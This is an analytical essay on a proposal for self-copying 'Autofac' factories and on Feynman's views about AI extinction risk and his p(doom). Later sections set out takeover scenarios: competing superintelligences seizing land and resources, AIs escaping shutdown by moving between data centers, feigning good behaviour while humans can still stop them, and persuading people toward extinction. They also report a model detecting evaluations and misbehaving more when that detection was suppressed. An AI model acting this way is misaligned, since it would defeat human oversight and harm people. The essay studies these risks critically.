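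By late 2026, the planning side looked better than the physical side. *MillBill* (2026) divides the work much as Feynman proposed. A mid-sized language model chooses the machining operations and cutting parameters, while ordinary software calculates the tool movements, simulates the cutting and returns the results so that the model can revise its plan. On the tasks tested, this arrangement outperformed stronger models that wrote their own geometry and toolpath code. But the cutting was simulated, so the tests did not cover physical problems such as a dirty part or a loose clamp.

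Robots on factory floors were doing narrower jobs. American Machinist's *Integrated Automation for Job Shops* (2026) describes a robot arm that loads workpieces into a machine tool after an operator has set it up. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that a humanoid from the Chinese company Agibot worked on an electronics production line for 140 continuous hours with a 99.9% success rate. That rate is impressive for a repetitive job, but if copying an Autofac took 5,000 operations, it would mean five failures per copy, and the operations would be far more varied. The robot could fix some of those failures by trying again.

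anithite, a LessWrong commenter who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, thinks existing AI might be enough to make factory automation reliable. Coding agents can already fix software faults that used to stop production, such as bugs in the code for loading pallets. But anithite also writes that current language models can't design anything mechanical.

### Alloys, tools and specialisation

Feynman answered the complaint that cutting tools wear out by pointing out that machinists used to make cutters from steel, though modern shops mostly use carbide. An Autofac could soften, sharpen and reharden steel cutters. Another commenter pointed out that the high-speed steel Feynman had in mind contains uncommon metals. When asked about the enormous number of standard alloys, Feynman guessed that he could manage with about six, just as he could manage with four sizes of screw.

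His plan for the motors was weaker. He had listed a magnet alloy for their cores, but a commenter called jbash explained that the cores are usually stacks of thin, insulated steel plates. Cutting each plate on a mill would take far too long. Feynman agreed that this "would be madness" and pointed to his sheet-rolling machine, which makes the sheet but doesn't cut out the plates.

When someone asked whether each generation would be less precise than the last, he replied that toolmakers had solved this problem between 1750 and 1840. They learned to make precise tools with less precise ones, partly by grinding surfaces with abrasive powder. He had forgotten to put the powder on the list, so he added it.

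The broader objection is that factories specialise for good reasons. Manufacturers use plastic and carbide because they are cheaper than the alternatives, and big plants save heat, materials and time. Jackson Wagner developed this objection in a comment on the post. Wagner suspected that Feynman had taken his small, self-contained box from old plans for space travel, where weight is tightly limited. Container ships can reach Baffin Island, so Wagner suggested sending a much larger network of factories, along with some workers for the jobs that are hard to automate. Wagner also pointed out that an AI able to replace machinists might soon replace design engineers, which would remove much of the reason for keeping the design simple.

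Feynman replied that he had chosen a small machine because it could copy itself faster. A full-size robotic shop would weigh 6,250 kg and take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years, one shop would have grown to 100,000 kg of shops, while a single 50 kg Autofac would have grown to 50 million kg of Autofacs. He could accept inefficiency as long as the products were worth more than the inputs, a test he thought much of Soviet industry had failed.

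This reply is strong while starter packs are plentiful. Once they run short, copying faster gains nothing, and the output from each set of electronics matters more. By Feynman's own scaling, a full-size shop produces about 25 times as much metalwork per week as an Autofac, and it may not need many more cameras or processors. He planned to build larger machines at the end, after most of the copying, but a shortage of electronics would make it sensible to build them much sooner. The result would look more like Wagner's factories.

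Feynman expected the project to take many years, and said he was too old and not healthy enough to start the company himself. He also thought a rival approach, in which humanoid robots gradually replace the workers in the factories that build them, might well succeed first. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that Agibot's production reached 15,000 humanoids in June 2026.

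### Abundance without superhuman AI

A commenter suggested that the abundance produced by Feynman's proposed billion AI-run factories might convince people they didn't need AGI. Feynman replied that this was why he was working on the scheme despite his "substantial p(doom)". He thought an AI below human level, and so not dangerous, could run the machines. People expect superhuman AI to bring material abundance, and they would have less reason to build it if they already had that abundance.

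Another of his comments in the same thread undermines this. When someone stressed how many fiddly details a real factory involves, he replied that the whole plan was infeasible "unless the controlling AI is near or above AGI." If so, the Autofac can't be built early enough to make AGI unnecessary.

Even if a weaker AI could do the job, abundance probably wouldn't slow the labs much. They compete to sell intellectual work, and governments and investors also want advanced AI for science, medicine and military power. Cheap steel goods are a poor substitute for any of these. Autofacs could even intensify the competition, because a better model would make every machine more productive, and cheaper machinery would make power plants and data centers easier to build. Feynman's argument is more persuasive to voters and politicians who support the race mainly because they hope it will end poverty.

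The machines could also let a hostile AI make things without human workers, which it otherwise couldn't do. One commenter noted that self-reproducing machines of ordinary size would have much of the power that people attribute to nanotechnology, and suggested mentioning them to anyone who dismisses nanotechnology. anithite pointed to the military implications of making goods in any quantity. In the post, Feynman mentions AI taking control only in the joke at the end.

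The need for starter packs, which his critics saw as a flaw, would offer some protection. As long as only human-run industry can make the electronics, people could stop the copying by cutting off the supply. But the machines already built would keep working until they wore out, which Feynman estimates would take at least 35 weeks.

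## How he thinks AI could end humanity, and how likely he thinks it is

In the catastrophe Feynman described to Shapira in their 2025 interview, superintelligent AIs run factories that, unlike the Autofacs, people have no way to stop. He spread the scenario over answers to many questions, but it amounts to this argument:

1. Several companies or governments build superintelligences with different aims.
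2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, so each AI gathers as much as it can. Its robots mine minerals and build factories, which build more robots.
3. The AIs compete instead of cooperating, and their competition leaves less and less room for people.
4. People can't stop them by force, and the AIs eventually stop respecting human ownership.
5. In the end the AIs take something that people can't live without, such as food, land or oxygen.

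Feynman expected this to take about ten years from the arrival of superintelligence. "When the elephants fight, the mice cry," he said.

Shapira asked whether a large number of AIs might work out as well as an economy of competing firms. Feynman answered that it doesn't help people if 17 firms use up the oxygen instead of one. He thought 17 were more likely to do it, because each would keep trying to get a little more. This resembles overfishing, where each boat gains from a bigger catch and all of them share the damage. Fishing fleets sometimes agree on quotas because they all lose if the fish run out, but AIs don't breathe, so they would have no such reason to save the oxygen.

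The AIs might still spare the Earth if some of them cared about people. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so AIs that had spread through the solar system could leave humanity its share while giving up almost nothing. A few of the 17 firms might bargain with the rest to do so. Feynman partly conceded this, saying that if all the AIs wanted people to survive, "maybe we wouldn't get squashed." His argument therefore depends on whether competition eliminates AIs that use any resources on people. Shapira thought it would, because the most likely winner is an AI that wants little except to reproduce, and Feynman agreed. That is plausible if the AIs are nearly equal and compete for a long time. An AI with a big lead could be generous and stay ahead, though sparing the Earth would mean giving up more at the start, when the Earth is all the AIs have.

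Feynman also accepted Yudkowsky's picture of how humanity might end, with AIs running the Earth as hot as they can while still getting rid of the heat. They would paint the planet black and store the atmosphere in cans to help it radiate. At the 300°C he mentioned, a black Earth would give off about 3 million terawatts, roughly 150,000 times the power humanity uses now. Sunlight would provide only about a twentieth of the power needed, which is why he imagined the planet covered in fusion reactors. To reach that level from today's energy use in ten years, the AIs would have to double their power supply every seven months. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast, but he thought an Autofac could copy itself in five weeks.

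### Yudkowsky's singleton and gradual disempowerment

Yudkowsky has concentrated on "foom", a very fast intelligence explosion in a single system. In this scenario, that system becomes a singleton, an AI without effective rivals, and kills everyone at the same moment. Feynman told Shapira that foom was certainly possible but that he worried a little more about many AIs fighting over resources. When Shapira suggested that nanotechnology would speed everything up, Feynman allowed that the fight might take days instead of years, which would bring his scenario closer to Yudkowsky's in speed.

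The number of AIs matters more, because it affects what would prevent the disaster. If there is one superintelligence, people survive as long as its makers get its goals right, but if there are many, one well-aligned system may not be enough.

Feynman called his scenario gradual disempowerment, "which is maybe not so gradual." He had read the best-known account of that idea, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on human work. As AI takes over that work, these institutions could drift away from what people want, even if AI improves slowly and no AI ever seeks power. In Feynman's version, superintelligences do seek power, so his view is somewhere between this account and Yudkowsky's.

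*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose control. Feynman assumes this too. Ten years of pushing people off their land would leave time for strikes, wars and financial crises, any of which could cut off the supply of chips. His scenario works only if the AIs' factories can do without the human economy by then.

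### Whether human ownership would hold

Shapira asked how people could lose everything if they still legally owned it. In Feynman's scenario, the AIs start with cheap land such as Oklahoma prairie or New Mexico desert, where they build factories, solar cells and data centers. More and more land becomes worth more to them than to its owners, until everyone lives in luxury city apartments and the AIs provide whatever people need. "And then one day stuff stops being provided." The owners can't complain to the AI that runs their company, because it has built a better successor and another firm has bought them out. After a few more changes, whoever is in charge doesn't care what the owners think. Feynman argued that power comes from being able to destroy things and kill people, and that economics is secondary.

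In this scenario, landowners and shareholders get rich until the supplies stop. They sell at rising prices and own part of an economy that is growing enormously, and even a tiny share of it would buy plenty of food. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could go hungry without anyone breaking the law, if AIs bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable. But that would mainly hurt people who own little, and for everyone to starve, property rights would have to fail.

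It might last. Heirs and pensioners today keep their property without working, partly because other owners want property to be secure. AIs that traded with each other would also want someone to enforce contracts, and they might worry about the precedent if one of them seized people's property.

However, AIs could respect each other's property and still take everyone else's. Something similar happened in Oklahoma, Feynman's own example. In the 1830s the US government forced Native American nations to move there and promised them the land permanently, but in 1889 it began opening parts of the territory to settlers, whose titles were secure. Kulveit and colleagues add that past governments that seized property or revoked rights still needed people, which limited how far they could go. AIs with their own factories and weapons would not need people.

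Feynman thought the AIs might keep believing in human ownership for some time. He compared this to the centuries people have spent explaining why God, who in his view doesn't exist, is in charge of the world. But he called the belief "not very robust" over many generations of AI. That seems right, though he gave no reason why it would fail within ten years.

### Persuasion

Feynman thought AIs were more likely to end humanity by persuasion than by attack. He told Shapira that they wouldn't bother to cut off the power if it was easier to convince everyone to die. An AI might persuade people not to have children, or entertain them so well that they lost interest in one another. He had read a book in which humanity, guided by AI, decides that it is a cancer on the planet and kills itself over two or three years, and he found this "chillingly plausible".

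To explain how an AI could be so persuasive, he imagined a person with a thousand tiny people in their head, all thinking a hundred times faster than normal. A staff of diplomats and comedy writers would work on every remark before the person made it.

Such an AI could probably win over a company's board or a majority of voters. Causing extinction is much harder, because the AI would have to persuade almost everyone, including those who avoid the internet and those whose religion encourages large families. A few thousand holdouts could eventually repopulate the Earth. If there were many AIs, as Feynman expected, they would also push people in different directions, and some would want human supporters. He was more convincing when he said that AIs could use mass movements to get people out of their way, after which they could take the resources without much resistance.

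### Alignment and rival makers

Feynman grew more hopeful about alignment partly because chatbots were better at discussing morality than he had expected. He thought AI companies had done a "pretty good job", and he credited them because he doesn't believe that greater intelligence automatically makes a system more moral.

But he also thought AI systems acquire motives that nobody chose. Some follow from their goals, since money, power and survival help with almost anything. Others are unexplained, such as Claude's habit of picking from the same small set when asked for a random number. This example is weak evidence of danger. People have favourite "random" numbers too, and Claude may have learned the habit from human writing. The habit shows that training can produce preferences nobody intended, but not that an AI would hurt anyone to satisfy them.

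He was more worried about how AIs would act than about what they would say. He told Shapira that any system that gets things done has to make trade-offs that leave some people worse off, and that one that is very good at it will be "even better at squishing people." But greater skill doesn't usually mean more harm, since a better engineer can build the same dam and flood fewer villages. A more capable AI does more harm if it doesn't care about the villages, or if a rival that ignores them would finish first.

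Shapira then described a plan he had heard from alignment researchers at AI companies, which was to build millions of friendly AIs at least as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and have them work on alignment. Feynman replied that other developers would want systems aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, the Republican Party or OpenAI. He expected disaster when Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had each trained a superintelligence with "slightly different desires". Shapira pointed out that this was a new objection. They had been discussing whether anyone could control such systems, and Feynman was now supposing that people could but would disagree about what to ask for.

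His reply is a good argument against the view that a technical solution would be enough, but it doesn't show that humanity would go extinct. The Chinese Communist Party, the Republican Party and OpenAI all want humanity to survive, so they could disagree about nearly everything else and still forbid their AIs to use up the oxygen. Feynman needs a reason why the AIs would break that rule, and he suggests the motives nobody chose and the pressure of competition. He also told Shapira that if people keep AI aligned all the way to superintelligence, things mostly turn out well. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that AIs serving different masters would crush everyone between them.

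### Why he thinks AI is hard to stop

When Shapira asked why people couldn't just switch the AIs off, Feynman said that nobody is in a position to make that decision. AIs run in many data centers, and an AI could move to another one before the power went out. If a company's chief executive tried to stop, the board would replace them with someone who wanted to keep the company alive. Something like the reverse happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days. That dispute wasn't about shutting down AI, but it showed how hard it is to act against a company's commercial interests. But OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 shows that managers can stop some of the work briefly.

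He also expected an AI to behave well while people could still shut it down, because it would know that they had the upper hand. He considered deception an ordinary part of dealing with others, like diplomacy, and saw nothing in how an AI works that would rule it out. He doubted that oversight devices would keep working on a system much smarter than the devices' designers. He found it hard to see how anyone could fix the problem once several superintelligences were running several autonomous factory systems.

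In December 2024 Feynman compared AI with mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognise them. Feynman had read much of a 300-page report on the danger and agreed that releasing one could be apocalyptic. But he thought mirror life was a much easier threat to deal with than fossil fuels, nuclear weapons or AI, because there is no strong argument for building it. In his view, fossil fuels are nearly indispensable, nuclear weapons can end any war, and AI keeps getting smarter because it is useful and harmless now, and dangerous only in "some uncertain future".

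The comparison explains well why warnings alone don't stop AI development. Companies and users benefit immediately, while everyone shares the risk of a harm that may never happen. It also suggests that AI will become easier to restrict once the harm is visible, as long as it becomes visible before the AIs can defend themselves.

### How he arrived at 43%

Feynman explained his p(doom) in a comment under the transcript, probably in October 2025 or soon after. He started with "a very imprecise 50% based on feels" and then moved it a few points every few weeks as the news made him more or less worried. It was once in the 70s. He put it at 43% in the interview, about three points lower than before, and at 41% in the comment.

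He was answering someone who had cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, which found that forecasters who give precise probabilities do better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts about world politics by rounding each forecast to the middle of a wider band and measuring how much accuracy it lost. With seven equal bands, the best forecasters' errors grew by an average of 86% for forecasts near 0 or 100%, but by only 1.8% for forecasts around 50%. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the study can't show whether precision helps over many years.

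It therefore gives little reason to prefer 43% to "about half". Even if 43% were exactly right, forecasting 50% would increase the expected squared error by only 2%.

Feynman wrote that his adjustments were easier to defend than his original number, and that "precision does not reflect accuracy." But the original number has much more influence on the result. Together, the news moved him from 50% to 41%, which cut his odds of doom by about 30%. The same reaction would move someone from 10% to 7%, or from 90% to 86%. His fall from the 70s was also large, cutting his odds to less than a third of what they had been. He may have been overreacting to the news.

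One of his last two adjustments was upward, after tests of how often Claude proposed evil courses of action. The rate had crept up over several versions and then dropped to zero because, he wrote, Claude had become smart enough to know when someone was testing it. He had predicted this in about 2002. The model was probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, which often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers found that it misbehaved more in some tests when they suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. This partly supports Feynman's explanation, though Anthropic still considered the model the best-aligned it had released.

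Feynman raises his p(doom) whenever something from an old doom scenario happens. This is reasonable only to the extent that he had doubted it would happen, and only if he also lowers the number when predicted problems fail to appear. He risks counting everything as bad news, since Sydney's bad behaviour persuaded him to stop working on AI and Claude's good behaviour later made him more worried. Separate evidence that Claude recognised the tests justifies the second reaction.

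Feynman lowered his estimate after the statement against building superintelligence, almost certainly the one from October 2025, which called for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. He thought the issue was gaining ground as nuclear disarmament had in the 1950s. In September 2026 Axios called the danger "a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people". By his reasoning, that should have lowered his estimate again, though rapid progress in AI may have raised it. The 41% appears to be the last figure he has published.

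Yudkowsky dislikes such numbers altogether. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* gives several objections, including that most people lack the training to state them meaningfully and that they serve socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". The first objection could apply to Feynman's starting point. His account of the adjustments is more useful than the number because it shows other people what would change his mind.

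### What he counts as doom

Estimates of p(doom) are hard to compare because people define doom differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean extinction, while others include civilisational collapse or loss of human control. It quotes estimates as high as 99.99%, from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers any number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

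Feynman counts an outcome as doom if humanity is gone within the next generation. He puts a scenario in which AIs persuade everyone not to have children, and the last people die of old age, right on the boundary. He might also count some slightly better outcomes as doom, but he doesn't count loss of control by itself. He told Shapira that a kindly singleton would be "very nice", and that AIs adopting a moral system that kept people more or less on top would be a good outcome. Kulveit and colleagues would call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if people lived comfortably. By their definition, Feynman's p(doom) would have to be higher than 43%.

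This threshold also shaped his answer to the economist Robin Hanson, who suggests thinking of AIs as humanity's descendants. Feynman would be content with a galaxy of flourishing machine civilisations in 10,000 years, or with people gradually turning into "weird cyborgs". He objected to being replaced now "because I love my wife and I don't want her to die", and he feared that the successors might have "the powers of gods and the morals of bacteria". He and Hanson differ more about what will happen than about what would be good. Hanson doesn't think people should accept being killed either but, as Shapira recalled, he doesn't expect AI to kill them any time soon.

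Feynman said little about the other 57%. In the best case, superintelligences "fix everything forever". He gave a very small probability to an AI keeping people because they are interesting, and added that humanity's long history might be worth more to it than a new and more complicated species. Mostly he thought that "somebody smarter than me will do the right thing." More than half of his estimate therefore has hardly any argument behind it, though it is sensible to allow for solutions one can't foresee.

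Shapira put his p(doom) at about 50% and said most of his hope lay in people deciding not to build superintelligence. If they did build it, he thought the chance of a good outcome was 25% or less. Feynman said he had no such elaborate tree of possibilities, so we can't tell from his 43% how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be once built. That estimate would be 43% if he were certain someone will build it, but about 72% if he thought the chance of that was only 60%.

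In the episode's introduction, which they recorded last, Shapira asked whether Feynman's mainline scenario was that humanity gets wiped out in the next decade or so. "It sure looks like that," he answered. His p(doom) was 43%, so he can't have meant that extinction was more likely than not. He may have meant that it was the most likely single scenario, since the other 57% covers many different ones.

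The ten-year timeframe is harder to explain. If the squeeze takes ten years after superintelligence arrives, extinction by about 2035 would require superintelligence almost immediately. Six months earlier, he had given only a 20% chance that it would arrive between January and August 2026. Unless he expected the much faster version with nanotechnology, his probability of extinction within ten years should have been well below 43%.
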